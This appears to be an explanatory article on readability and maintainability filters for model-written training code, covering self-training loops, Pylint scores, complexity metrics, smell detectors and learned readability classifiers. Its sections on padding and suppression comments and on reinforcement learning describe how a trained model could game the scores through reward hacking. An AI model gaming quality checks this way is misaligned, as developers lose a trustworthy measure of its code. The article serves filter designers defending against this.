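# Readability and maintainability filters for model-generated training code

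## Why code that passes its tests may need a second filter

A code model is a language model that writes programs from descriptions of what they should do. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text and code, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Models now write many of those examples. Meta produced more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples to fine-tune its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

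Model-written code is easy to produce, but some of it is wrong, so developers check it before they train on it. They usually run unit tests, which are short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. A test gate keeps a generated program for training only if it passes its tests. Some developers add a quality filter, which keeps or drops a program based on a score for readability, style or maintainability. The score may come from a linter (a program that reports violations of fixed rules in source code without running it), a complexity formula, a small trained classifier or a language model with a grading rubric.

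### The self-training loop

Self-training means fine-tuning a model on those of its own samples that passed a filter. With both filters in place, one round runs as follows:

1. The model writes several programs for each of a set of programming tasks.
2. An isolated machine runs every program against the tests for its task.
3. The test gate drops every program that fails a test.
4. The quality filter scores the survivors and drops the low scorers.
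5. The developers fine-tune the model on the programs that remain.
6. The fine-tuned model writes the programs for the next round.

In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had language models write both programming puzzles and their solutions. They checked the solutions with a Python interpreter, and fine-tuning on the correct ones more than doubled the models' test accuracy.

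*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account, using a loop without step 4. It used Google's PaLM 2 models and 2,342 introductory problems from the APPS collection. The model wrote 64 programs per problem, and the tests scored each 0 or 1. At most ten correct programs per problem went into the training set, so that easy problems would not crowd out hard ones. Each round fine-tuned the original pretrained model afresh, which did much better on a separate benchmark than continuing from the previous round's model. Scores on unseen APPS problems rose by 5.6% for a smaller model and 6.4% for a larger one. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round. The second round made results worse, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small set of problems.

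*V-STaR* (2024) describes two variants of the loop. The Self-Taught Reasoner keeps one correct solution per problem and repeats the cycle, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws several solutions and runs a single round. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls the second a standard method for training agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Passing the tests is still often the only filter. For *Marathoner* (2026), the Kimi K3 model attempted 53,000 tasks in three software environments, and a run counted as a success only if its result passed every unit test. The 40,820 runs that passed were labelled "high-quality" and used to fine-tune another model, although passing was the only condition they had met.

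Some filter is necessary. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), GLM-4.6 averaged 0.205 across a group of benchmarks after fine-tuning on its own unfiltered runs and 0.421 after fine-tuning on filtered ones. Meta found that training its largest Llama 3 model on its own raw output didn't help, and sometimes made it worse, until the team added feedback from running the code.

### What the test gate leaves undecided

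*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) defines the test gate as a function of a program and a task. The function returns 1 if the program passes the task's whole test suite and 0 otherwise, so no other property of the program affects the result.

One task in HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 hand-written Python problems, is to sum the odd elements at even positions in a list of integers, counting positions from zero. Here is one solution.

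```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

And here is another.

```python
def solution(lst):
    r, f = 0, True
    for i in range(len(lst)):
        if f:
            if lst[i] % 2 == 1:
                r = r + lst[i]
            else:
                r = r + 0
            f = False
        else:
            if not f:
                f = True
    return r
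```

Both versions return 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 and 0 for the list 30, 13, 24, 321. They agree on every list of integers, so more tests of the output would not distinguish them. Both get a score of 1, even though the second version has a flag with a meaningless name, a branch that adds zero and a condition that is always true.

Filtering by tests removes failing programs but doesn't change the ratio of convoluted to clear code among those that pass. In Singh and colleagues' formulation, fine-tuning maximises the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where x is the task, y a program, r the test result and p the probability that the model gives to the program. The target distribution is proportional to r(x, y) · p(y | x), which is the model's old distribution with the failures removed and the rest scaled up. Suppose that of 100 samples, 40 fail, 45 pass but are convoluted, and 15 pass and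 are clear. A model that faithfully imitates the 60 passing programs will write convoluted code 75% of the time, up from 45%, and clear code 25% of the time, up from 15%. The ratio is 3 to 1 both before and after training.

A quality filter multiplies r by a second term, s(y), which is 1 for programs that score well and 0 for the others. If s separates the two functions above, the filter removes the convoluted one from the training set. If s depends on something else, such as the number of comments, the filter shifts the model towards that.

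One argument against filtering code that has already passed its tests is that any quality filter narrows the range of solutions. *GenX* (2024) picks at random among the correct solutions to a problem at each training step, on the view that a diverse range of solutions may make a model better at writing code. It standardises the formatting, but only to catch duplicates.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code. As background, it cites a study in which static analyzers, tools that inspect code without running it, found style or maintainability issues in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions. It also cites a more relevant preprint from Sonar, which found no direct correlation between how often a model passes tests and how many issues its passing solutions contain. Kadam treats the preprint as weak evidence, and Sonar has a commercial interest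 in the finding because it sells a static analyzer.

There is also little point in removing flaws from training code unless they carry over into what the trained model writes. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on this link. Controlled experiments show that filtering or rewriting the training data can change the quality of the output in particular settings, but few studies vary one property of a dataset while holding the model and the way of using it constant.

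Developers of coding agents have started to filter training data by more than test results. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) ranks 155,144 successful agent runs by a structural score that penalises behaviour such as repeatedly inspecting the same files. Models trained on the top-ranked runs fixed more software bugs than models trained on random or bottom-ranked ones. The score measures how the agent worked, but not whether the final code is clear. In *MetaCurate*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) note that designing such filters takes considerable human expertise, and they automate the design by revising a filter wherever its rankings disagree with a judge's preferences.

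### Readability, maintainability and idiom

Software engineers have a shared vocabulary for quality in ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 text the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The standard divides product quality into nine characteristics. Functional correctness, which tests check, belongs to the one it calls functional suitability. Maintainability is a separate characteristic, the capability of a product to be "modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". It has five parts:

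- modularity: a change to one component does not spread to others;
- reusability: the code can serve in more than one system;
- analysability: maintainers can find the cause of a failure, pick out the parts to change and foresee the impact of a change;
- modifiability: maintainers can change the code without adding defects or degrading what is there;
- testability: maintainers can design and run an objective test of whether it meets a requirement.

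Maintainability is how easily and safely people can change the code later. The two functions above differ in this respect. If the task changes to every third position, the first needs a 3 in place of a 2, while the second needs a counter in place of its flag and new logic around it.

Readability is how easily a person can read a piece of code and say what it does. The standard does not list it. Kadam files it with maintainability, together with naming, structure, complexity and idiomatic style, under analysability and modifiability. That is a sensible way to sort a literature, but readable code can still be hard to change:

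```python
def book_price(net):
    return net * 1.20

def game_price(net):
    return net * 1.20

def game_refund(gross):
    return gross / 1.20
```

These functions are easy to follow. But if 1.20 stands for a 20% sales tax and a hundred such functions are spread over a dozen files, then when the tax rate changes, somebody has to find every 1.20 and work out whether it is the tax or a profit margin of the same size. If they miss one, the shop refunds the wrong amount. A single named constant would have prevented the problem, though someone reading only one function would hardly notice the difference.

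Idiomatic code uses the constructs that experienced users of the language or project would expect. The expression `lst[::2]` in the first solution is idiomatic Python for "every second element", but someone in their first week of Python will probably find it opaque and might do better with a plain loop over numbered positions. This is why the phrase "intended maintainers" in the standard matters. arc42, a reference site on software quality, quotes a technical report by Kazman and colleagues on how measured maintainability may depend on who does the work and how skilled they are. Designers of a quality filter that gives each file one number are assuming some reader, whether or not they thought about which. Idiom also varies between projects, and a filter that scores a function in isolation can't account for the conventions of the code around it.

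### Pass@1 and best-of-n

Test results reach the literature mostly as pass@1, the share of tasks that a single sample solves, as judged by tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it, along with the more general pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. They drew n samples per task (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

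pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that k samples picked from the n all fail. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c / n. The formula doesn't depend on how the passing programs look, so a quality filter could make a model's code much clearer without changing pass@1.

Best-of-n means drawing n samples for a task and keeping the one a ranker scores highest. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per task. With 100 samples per task, it solved 44.5% when the ranker was the model's own average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when the ranker was the tests themselves, which is the most any ranker could have achieved with those samples. Ranking by the sum of the log-probabilities instead of their average could do slightly worse than picking at random, so a ranker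 that seems reasonable may still be harmful.

The natural way to select for quality is to run the tests first and then rank the passing programs by quality score. The top-ranked program can go to a user or into a training set. Compared with a fixed cut-off, best-of-n has the advantage of keeping a program for every task that has at least one passing program. A larger n makes the selection stricter, since the top scorer among 100 programs tends to be more extreme than the better of two.

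### Dropping, rewriting and rewarding

Meta's team used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade coding samples 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for style, and kept only samples that scored 2 in total. Benchmark results fell, mainly because this filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard tasks. The team then revised responses to the most challenging tasks until they satisfied the same judge, and reported that the resulting balance of quality and difficulty gave the best results.

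Dropping samples can only select from programs that already exist, and it may remove whole tasks from the training set. A filter can also drop just part of a sample. Slinko and colleagues kept agent runs that failed their tests but excluded the steps that a critic model marked as wrong from the training signal. This produced a gain of 3.7%, compared with 2.4% from discarding failed runs. Rewriting keeps the task but adds new code, which may contain new bugs and has to be tested again. Rewriting code repeatedly until a judge accepts it also favors whatever the judge accepts, which may not be better code.

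The remaining use of the score is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Singh and colleagues contrast this with their own loop, which collects a whole dataset from a fixed version of the model before training. Standard reinforcement learning updates the model continually and samples from the latest version, so each small shift towards a higher score affects the next batch of programs. This gives the model many more chances to drift into reward hacking, where its programs score well but lack the quality the score is meant to measure.

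One signal can serve in more than one of these roles. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to write unit tests, then uses such tests both to pick the best of several programs and as the reward for training a different model. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes language-model judges that choose among candidate programs and supply feedback for revisions. In one case, researchers used a judge to align CodeLlama-7B with coding preferences, after which its code followed the preferred style more closely and was more often correct. A score that works in one role may fail in another, because the optimization pressure on it differs.

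### Who wrote the code

It also matters whether the filtered code was written by people, another model, or the model being trained. *RepoST* (2025) labels code from another model "Distill" and code from the model being trained "Self". Distillation is training a model on the output of a stronger one.

Human-written code usually arrives in bulk and without a test suite that is easy to run, so a quality filter may be the only filter applied to it. Chen and colleagues collected 179 GB of Python from GitHub and dropped files that looked auto-generated, contained few alphanumeric characters or had very long lines, which left 159 GB. A filter on such a corpus can select from the habits of many programmers, while a filter on a model's own samples can select only from what that model writes. If the model almost never writes a clear version of a function, the filter has little to select. Filtering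 for correctness has the same limit. *Agnostics* (2025) found self-training of this kind prohibitively expensive for contest problems in less common programming languages. Training on another model's code can introduce habits that the student lacks, including bad ones.

The source of training code affects a model's test results even without a quality filter. For about 5,000 mathematics questions, Singh and colleagues got better results by training on one model-written solution per question than on one human-written solution. They also found that a small model learned more from a larger model's solutions than from its own. Meta's smaller Llama 3 models improved when trained on a larger model's output, but the largest did not benefit from training on its own output without execution feedback. Success with filtered GitHub files is therefore only indirect evidence about filtering a model's own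 samples.

Whether the second filter is worth adding depends on two questions. The first is whether code with a high score is easier for people to understand and change, or only looks tidy. The second is how selecting training code by score affects the trained model's test results and the code it writes.

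## How linters, complexity metrics and smell detectors score code

Some quality filters use tools that programmers already run on their own code. Such a tool returns a list of warnings, a number or both. The scores follow fixed counting rules, so anyone can work them out by hand. Here again is the clear solution for summing the odd elements at even positions in a list. Suppose it is the only thing in its file.

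```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

A model might also write this file for the same task:

```python
"""Sum selected elements of a list."""

def solution(lst: list[int]) -> int:
    """Sum the odd elements at even positions.
    Args:
        lst: The integers to choose from.
    Returns:
        The sum of the chosen integers.
    """
    if not lst:
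        return 0
    if len(lst) == 1:
        if lst[0] % 2 == 1:
            return lst[0]
        return 0
    total = 0
    for value in lst[::2]:
        if value % 2 == 1:
            total += value
    return total
```

The docstrings (the descriptions in triple quotes) and the type hints (`list[int]` and `int`) help a reader. The special cases for empty and one-element lists are unnecessary because the loop already handles both. Deleting the six lines from `if not lst` to the second `return 0` would not change any result.

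### Pylint's score

Pylint is a linter for Python. Debian's *pylint(1)*, the manual page for the tool, lists five classes of message:

- convention: the code breaks a programming standard;
- refactor: the code has a bad smell;
- warning: the code has a problem specific to Python;
- error: the code probably has a bug;
- fatal: something stopped Pylint from processing the file.

Pylint's *Standard Checkers* gives the default formula that turns these messages into a score:

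score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactor + convention) / statements

Pylint's score can't go below 0, and any fatal message sets it to 0. According to Pylint, the formula had no lower bound before version 2.13.0, so old scores can be negative.

The short file has two statements, the `def` and the `return`. It gets two convention messages because neither the file nor the function has a docstring. Its score is 10 − 10 × 2/2 = 0. The long file has 12 statements and gets no messages, so it scores 10.

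Pylint can exempt short functions from the docstring rule, but by default it exempts only names that start with an underscore. Renaming the function to `_solution` would therefore remove one message and raise the score from 0 to 5 with no other change to the code. The special cases in the long file don't affect its score, which is 10 with or without them. The convoluted solution in the previous section, with its meaningless flag and its branch that adds zero, has 11 statements, so the same two missing docstrings would lower its score by only 1.8 points.

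Pylint also reports functions that are too large, by default those with more than 50 statements, 12 branches, 15 local variables or 5 arguments. But a function that exceeds the statement limit gets only one message for it, however long the function is. That message lowers the score of a 100-statement file by 0.1 points, while a missing docstring lowers the score of a file containing only a two-statement function by 5 points.

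Convention messages account for most of the penalty in practice. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (Afrin, Xu and Mastropaolo, 2025) ran Pylint on Python programs written by CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder models. On 161 HumanEval tasks, the programs from CodeLlama 7B drew 393 convention messages, 32 refactor messages, 28 warnings and 36 errors. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved more than twice as many tasks, and its programs drew only one error but 397 convention messages. Under the formula's weights, convention messages make up 62% of the penalty for CodeLlama's programs and 90% for DeepSeek-Coder's. These counts include programs that failed their tests. A test gate would remove many of the programs with real errors, so a Pylint filter that runs after it would mostly count convention violations per statement.

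Pylint can also report errors in a program that passes its tests. The bug may lie on a path that the tests never reach, or the message may be a false alarm. For example, Pylint can miss object attributes that a program creates while it runs and report correct code as an error. Debian documents an option for handling these attributes. Each false alarm of this kind lowers the score as much as five missing docstrings.

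### Padding and suppression

A file with 20 statements and 3 convention messages scores 10 − 10 × 3/20 = 8.5. If one of its statements also draws an error, the weighted total rises from 3 to 8, and the score falls to 10 − 10 × 8/20 = 6.0. That is below the 7.0 cut-off for SwallowCode, a Python training corpus. Adding 20 clean statements without fixing the error raises the score to 10 − 10 × 8/40 = 8.0, and the file passes. Seven would be enough, since 10 − 10 × 8/27 is just over 7.0.

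The padding can be any code that triggers no linter message, such as a needless special case or a calculation spread over several assignments. The special cases in the long file above add six clean statements.

Without the division by number of statements, a long file would almost always score worse than a short one, because it has more places to go wrong. But with the division, a file can score higher either by having fewer problems or by having more statements. Idiomatic Python often does in one statement what plainer code does in several, so each message lowers an idiomatic file's score more. One convention message would take 1.7 points off the long function, which has six statements without its special cases, and 5 points off the short one.

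A filter with a fixed cut-off will keep a larger share of wordy files than concise ones, even though most files on GitHub weren't written with a training filter in mind. A model that trains against the score has more opportunity to exploit it, and Kadam reports that optimising a single automated quality signal invites gaming.

Programmers can also silence Pylint with comments. A comment can turn off a message for one line, for the next line or for a block, as Pylint shows in its examples, and Pylint's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how a comment at the top of a file does the same for the whole file. This comment raises the short file's score from 0 to 10:

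```python
# pylint: disable=missing-module-docstring,missing-function-docstring
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

In the 20-statement example, adding a comment that silences the error brings the score back to 8.5. The comment isn't a statement, so it doesn't change the denominator.

Suppression comments have a legitimate use because linters raise false alarms, but Pylint's default score ignores them. Pylint can report when a comment silences a message and when a comment silences nothing, but both reports are off by default, according to Pylint's *suppressed-message / I0020* and *useless-suppression / I0021*. Even when a developer turns them on, they count as informational messages, which the default formula leaves out.

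Filter developers can fix this by deleting the comments before they run Pylint, which also keeps the trained model from learning to write them. Alternatively, they can switch the reports on and replace the formula with their own, since Pylint lets users write the scoring expression and include the number of informational messages in it.

### Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function's control flow. Afrin and colleagues give the general formula M = E − N + 2Q for a graph of the code with N nodes (pieces of code), E edges (possible jumps between them) and Q connected components (1 for a single function). An `if` without an `else` has three nodes: the condition, the body and the code after it. It also has three edges, because the condition leads either to the body or past it, and the body leads to the code after it. So M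 = 3 − 3 + 2 = 2.

Tools usually count the decisions in the code and add one, without building the graph. Radon, a Python metrics tool, adds one for each `if`, `elif`, `for`, `while`, `except`, `and` and `or`, and nothing for `else`, according to its *Introduction to Code Metrics*. A comprehension or generator expression, which writes a loop as a single expression, also adds one. A worked example from Radon shows that a filter inside it adds another. The short function therefore scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The long one has four `if` statements and a loop, so it scores 6. Radon grades scores from 1 to 5 as A and from 6 to 10 as B.

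Without the special cases, the long function would also score 3, so cyclomatic complexity detects the waste that Pylint's score missed. But Radon also adds one for each `assert` and each `with`, which penalises good habits such as checking assumptions and using the standard construct that closes files safely.

The count also varies between tools. Qt's *what is cyclomatic complexity* counts `if a and b` as one decision because its rules ignore the length of a boolean expression, while Radon counts it as two. Qt's rules also give two `if` statements the same score whether they are consecutive or nested, although readers generally have to keep more in mind to follow the nested version.

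Cognitive complexity is meant to account for nesting. Code Climate, a code-analysis service, says it measures how hard a unit of code is to understand intuitively. Afrin and colleagues give the score as a base value plus an increment for each conditional or nested structure. Under the usual rules, an `if` or a loop adds 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it. Two `if` statements in a row score 1 + 1 = 2, and one inside the other scores 1 + 2 = 3.

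In the long function, the two outer `if` statements and the loop add 1 each, and the two inner `if` statements add 2 each, for a total of 7. The short function scores 0 if the tool counts only statements, but would score 3 if the tool treated the generator expression like the loop it replaces. Code Climate's report on one open-source project uses a limit of 5, which the long function would exceed, and flags a function that scores 19.

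### Halstead volume and the Maintainability Index

Complexity counts ignore everything between the branches. Maurice Halstead proposed a measure of the whole text in a 1977 book. According to SciTools' *Halstead*, his approach splits a program into operators, such as keywords and symbols, and operands, such as names and numbers. If N is the total number of operators and operands and η is the number of distinct ones, the volume is

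V = N × log₂ η

Choosing one of η vocabulary items takes log₂ η bits, so V is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the program.

Tools differ in what they count as operators and operands. According to the list in Tessl's documentation, Radon counts arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and combined operators such as `+=`. A GitHub bug report notes that Radon also counts a whole sub-expression as an operand, and argues that Halstead meant only variables. Under Radon's rule, the short function has two operators (`%` and `==`) and four operands (`x`, `2`, `1` and `x % 2`), all distinct, so its volume is 6 × log₂ 6 = 15.5. The long function has 7 operators (4 distinct) and 13 operands (9 distinct), so its volume is 20 × log₂ 13 = 74.0.

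SciTools' Understand tool also counts keywords and most punctuation as operators, according to *Halstead Total Operators (N1)*. Under this rule, the short function has 13 operators and 10 operands, 16 of them distinct, so its volume is 23 × log₂ 16 = 92. This is higher than the long function's volume under Radon's rule, so a cut-off chosen for one tool can't be reused for another.

The Maintainability Index combines the volume V, the cyclomatic complexity G and the number of source lines L. Some versions also use C, the percentage of comment lines. Radon lists four versions:

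- original: 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L;
- SEI (the Software Engineering Institute): 171 − 5.2 log₂ V − 0.23 G − 16.2 log₂ L + 50 sin √(2.4 C);
- Visual Studio: the original multiplied by 100/171, with a minimum of 0;
- Radon: the original plus 50 sin √(2.4 C), multiplied by 100/171, with a minimum of 0.

The short function has 2 source lines and no comments. The long file has 12 source lines, leaving out docstrings and blank lines. By default, Radon counts the lines of a multi-line string as comments, so the six-line docstring makes C equal to 50% of the source lines. These are the results:

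| Version of the index | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 144.8 | 107.0 |
| SEI | 133.5 | 128.9 |
| Visual Studio | 84.7 | 62.6 |
| Radon | 84.7 | 91.6 |

A higher index is supposed to mean more maintainable code. Three versions give the short function the higher score, but Radon's gives it to the long one. In Radon's version, the docstring alone adds 29 points to the long file's score. Any other text of the same length would add as many, because the formula doesn't measure what the comments say.

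The comment term also behaves strangely because it is a sine. It peaks at about 59 lines of comment per 100 lines of source, then declines, and becomes negative above about 236. The long file's six-line docstring would raise the score of a 12-line function, but adding it to the short function, which has only 2 lines, would make C 300% and lower the score in Radon's version from 84.7 to 73.2.

According to Radon's documentation, C must be in radians, which turns 50% into 0.87. Before scaling, Radon adds about 50 points for the docstring, but a tool that put 50 into the formula directly would subtract about 50.

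Most of the remaining variation comes from length. In the original version of the index, doubling the number of lines lowers the score by 11.2 points, about as much as adding 49 branches at 0.23 points each. Radon's documentation describes the index as "a very experimental metric". Radon gives an A to any score above 19, so its grades hardly distinguish between functions at this scale, and both functions easily get an A.

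### Where the scores disagree

Put side by side, the scores give opposite verdicts on the two files:

| Score | Short | Long | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pylint | 0.0 | 10.0 | Long |
| Cyclomatic complexity (Radon) | 3 | 6 | Short |
| Cognitive complexity (statements only) | 0 | 7 | Short |
| Halstead volume (Radon) | 15.5 | 74.0 | Short |
| Maintainability Index (original) | 144.8 | 107.0 | Short |
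| Maintainability Index (Radon) | 84.7 | 91.6 | Long |

A Pylint filter with a cut-off of 7.0 keeps only the long file, while a filter that allows a cognitive complexity of at most 5 keeps only the short one. A developer who applied both would drop both files and lose the task from the training set. The short file would pass both filters if it had one docstring for the file and one for the function.

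The scores disagree because they count different things. Pylint's score reflects missing documentation but not needless branches, and the reverse is true of the complexity scores. Radon's index reflects both, but in this example the docstring affects it more than the extra code does. A formula can't determine which file people find easier to understand.

Combining the scores would help only if the weights were sensible. If a developer averaged Pylint's score with a complexity grade, points for docstrings could offset the penalty for special cases. It would be better to check the properties separately, for example by requiring a docstring and then choosing the simplest program that has one. Best-of-n sampling makes this possible because it usually produces several passing programs to compare.

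### Smell detectors

A smell detector looks for structural patterns that suggest future maintenance trouble. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) distinguishes two main ways to do this without running the code. A metric-based detector compares measurements, such as the number of methods in a class, with thresholds. A rule-based detector matches patterns in the syntax, such as a block that catches an error and does nothing with it.

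Paul and colleagues consider the thresholds arbitrary. Pylint's message for functions with more than 50 statements would disappear if someone cut a 60-statement function in half and called the halves `part_one` and `part_two`, but a reader would then have to follow the same logic through two functions.

The paper's own study used three detectors for Java, because no single one covered every smell. PMD and Checkstyle found most of the implementation smells, such as unused variables, inconsistent names, missing comments and copied blocks. Checkstyle also has a rule against magic numbers, which are unexplained numbers in the code. A rule like this would flag every 1.20 in the previous section's sales-tax example. The third tool, DesigniteJava, looks for design smells, such as modules that depend on each other in a circle or a class hierarchy that is too deep.

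A detector produces a list of violations, which someone then has to turn into a score. Paul and colleagues count every violation in a solution. They contrast this with a study by Feischl and Kern, who count each type of smell at most once per sample. If a file hard-codes the number 1.20 in ten places, it has ten violations by the first method and one by the second. Counting every violation penalises long files, while counting types gives the same score to a file with one violation and a file with many of the same type.

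Deciding how many smells are too many is also hard. Paul and colleagues compare each model's solutions with human-written answers to the same tasks, which avoids setting a limit. Code from four models available in 2023 had 63% more smells on average than the human-written code. The increase was 73% for implementation smells and 21% for design smells. A quality filter could likewise compare each program with others for the same task, so that hard tasks don't lose all their solutions merely because they need longer code.

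A fixed limit would be risky even for a single model. Afrin and colleagues ran PMD on Java programs from CodeLlama 7B and found about 59 code-style violations per program on one benchmark and about 7 on another. The programs averaged 29 and 25 lines respectively, so length can't explain the difference.

Detectors can also differ on whether a model's code has improved. SonarCloud, the online version of the SonarQube analyzer, measures maintainability by the number of code smells. When Afrin and colleagues tested a compressed version of CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval, the number of smells fell from 47 to 28, but Pylint reported 32 refactor messages both before and after.

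### What a single file can't reveal

Most of these scores need only the syntax tree of one file, the structure a parser builds from the source text. The tree is enough to compute cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and Radon's version of Halstead volume, and to check rules about names, docstrings and nesting. The Maintainability Index also needs line counts from the text.

Some Pylint rules check that an imported library exists and has the function a program calls. To apply them, Pylint has to find the library. If the library isn't installed on the machine that runs the filter, Pylint reports an error for a valid import, which lowers the score of a 20-statement file by 2.5 points. Developers who filter code in bulk need to install the libraries or turn those rules off.

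Other problems can't be assessed from a single module. A tool has to read the other modules to detect a circular dependency or judge how tightly a class is tied to other classes. It also has to read them to find code copied between files. By default, Pylint looks for stretches of at least four similar lines, ignoring comments, docstrings, imports and function signatures. If a filter runs Pylint on each file separately, it misses a function copied from elsewhere in the project. Even when Pylint can read the whole project, it misses new code that does the same work as an existing helper function but is written differently.

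Pylint checks whether a name has the right format and isn't on a short list of bad names, such as `foo` and `bar`, but not whether it describes the code accurately. Giving Pylint more files to analyze wouldn't change this.

```python
def remove_expired(users):
    """Remove the expired users."""
    return [user for user in users if user.expired]
```

This function keeps the expired users and removes everyone else. If the task was to list expired accounts, it passes its tests. Its name is in the right format, it has a docstring and its complexity is low. But anyone who trusts the name when calling it will delete the wrong accounts.

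Rules also can't determine whether an abstraction is right. Suppose the shop in the sales-tax example uses 1.20 both for the tax and for its profit margin. A model can satisfy a rule against magic numbers by defining `RATE = 1.20` once and using it everywhere. When the tax changes and somebody updates `RATE`, the profit margin changes too. The original code allowed the two to vary separately. To get this right, the author has to know why the numbers are equal, and the source code may not contain that information.

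A project-wide analyzer could find some of these problems, but much training code isn't part of a project. The programs in a typical self-training loop are standalone answers to exercises. Rules about coupling and duplication across files have no other files to check, so a clean result doesn't show how the model would write code in a real project.

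## How learned classifiers score code

A fixed rule can check whether a function has a docstring, but not whether the docstring is accurate. A person can check that, and a large language model sometimes can, but having either read every file on GitHub would cost too much. A learned classifier is cheaper. Its developers collect ratings for a sample of code, then train a small model to predict the ratings other code would get.

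What a classifier measures depends on what its raters judged. Some rated the code's readability, some how much a beginner would learn from it, and some how well it met written criteria. Most of the code they rated came from public repositories, so people wrote most of it.

### Readability models

A readability model is a statistical model trained on people's ratings of how readable code snippets are. Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, built the first general one for source code. They had 120 students score the same 100 snippets of open-source Java on a scale from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). Two thirds were taking first- or second-year courses. Buse and Weimer left "readability" undefined because they wanted the students' own idea of it.

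Each snippet had exactly three simple statements, such as assignments or function calls, along with any comments, blank lines and `if` or loop headers among them. The snippets averaged 7.7 lines. Buse and Weimer wanted to study low-level details without context or complexity, so the students mostly couldn't tell what the program was for or whether the snippet belonged where it was.

The students agreed only moderately. The typical student's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the average rating, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rank the snippets in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The model's correlation was higher, at 0.71. This is not very surprising, since the model learned to predict the average, and averaging 120 ratings removes most of the individual taste.

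The model uses 25 surface features of a snippet, such as the average and maximum line length. The most useful were the average numbers of identifiers and parentheses per line and the average line length, all of which count against a snippet. Comments and blank lines count in its favour, and blank lines matter more. The model correctly classified about 80% of the snippets as readable or unreadable.

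None of these features depends on what the words mean. In *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability*, Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2017) added features based on vocabulary, such as how many of the terms in identifiers appear in an English dictionary, how many words the comments share with the identifiers, and how easy the comments are to read. They tested the features on 660 snippets from three collections: Buse and Weimer's, one of 360 snippets rated by more than 5,000 people, and one of 200 complete Java methods rated by nine students. Buse and Weimer's features alone classified 77.1% of the snippets correctly, the new features alone 77.0%, and all the available features together 84.4%.

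Even these features only approximate meaning. The function `remove_expired` from the previous section keeps the expired users and removes everyone else, but its docstring is "Remove the expired users." Scalabrino and colleagues divide the number of terms that the comments and identifiers share by the number of terms in either. If the function's name counts as an identifier, `remove_expired` scores 1.0, the maximum. The same function with the accurate name `list_expired` and the docstring "List the expired users." would also score 1.0.

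The strongest of the new features was the readability of the comments. It uses the Flesch-Kincaid formula for ordinary prose:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means easier text. For simplicity, Scalabrino and colleagues count every group of consecutive vowels as a syllable, including a silent "e". By that rule, "Remove the expired users." has nine syllables in four words and scores 12. "Get old rows." has three syllables in three words and scores 119, although it tells the reader less.

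The two classes are also less precise than the ratings they are based on. The students' mean rating for the 200 methods was 3.6, so the team called anything below 3.6 unreadable and everything else readable. A method rated 3.5 went into the same class as one rated 1.5. Finer distinctions are harder to predict. *Predicting Multiclass Java Code Readability* compares 14 algorithms on 200 Java functions labelled readable, neutral or unreadable, and the best one was right 61.1% of the time. Someone choosing among ten passing programs needs those finer distinctions, because few of the ten will be very hard to read.

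More recent models use deep learning, which removes the need to design features by hand, according to *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025). They still need human ratings for training, and ratings of human-written snippets may not carry over to model-written code. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) reports only a limited correlation between existing models' scores and programmers' labels for 120 AI-generated snippets.

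### Educational-value classifiers

A hundred rated snippets are enough to fit a model with 25 features, but too few to train one that takes the code itself as input. Developers of code models got enough ratings by replacing the student raters with a large language model, which can rate a hundred thousand files.

The best-known early case is phi-1, a small Python model from Microsoft. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with more than 35 million files and samples from GitHub and Stack Overflow. After looking through random samples, they complained that many depended on other files, did no meaningful computation, or buried their logic in complex or poorly documented functions. They wanted training data that resembled a good textbook.

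"Textbooks Are All You Need" describes a classifier trained on GPT-4's ratings of about 100,000 code samples. GPT-4 rated each sample's educational value "for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". An existing code model then turned each rated sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, learned to predict the rating from the embedding. Filtering reduced the dataset from more than 35 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) to about 6 billion.

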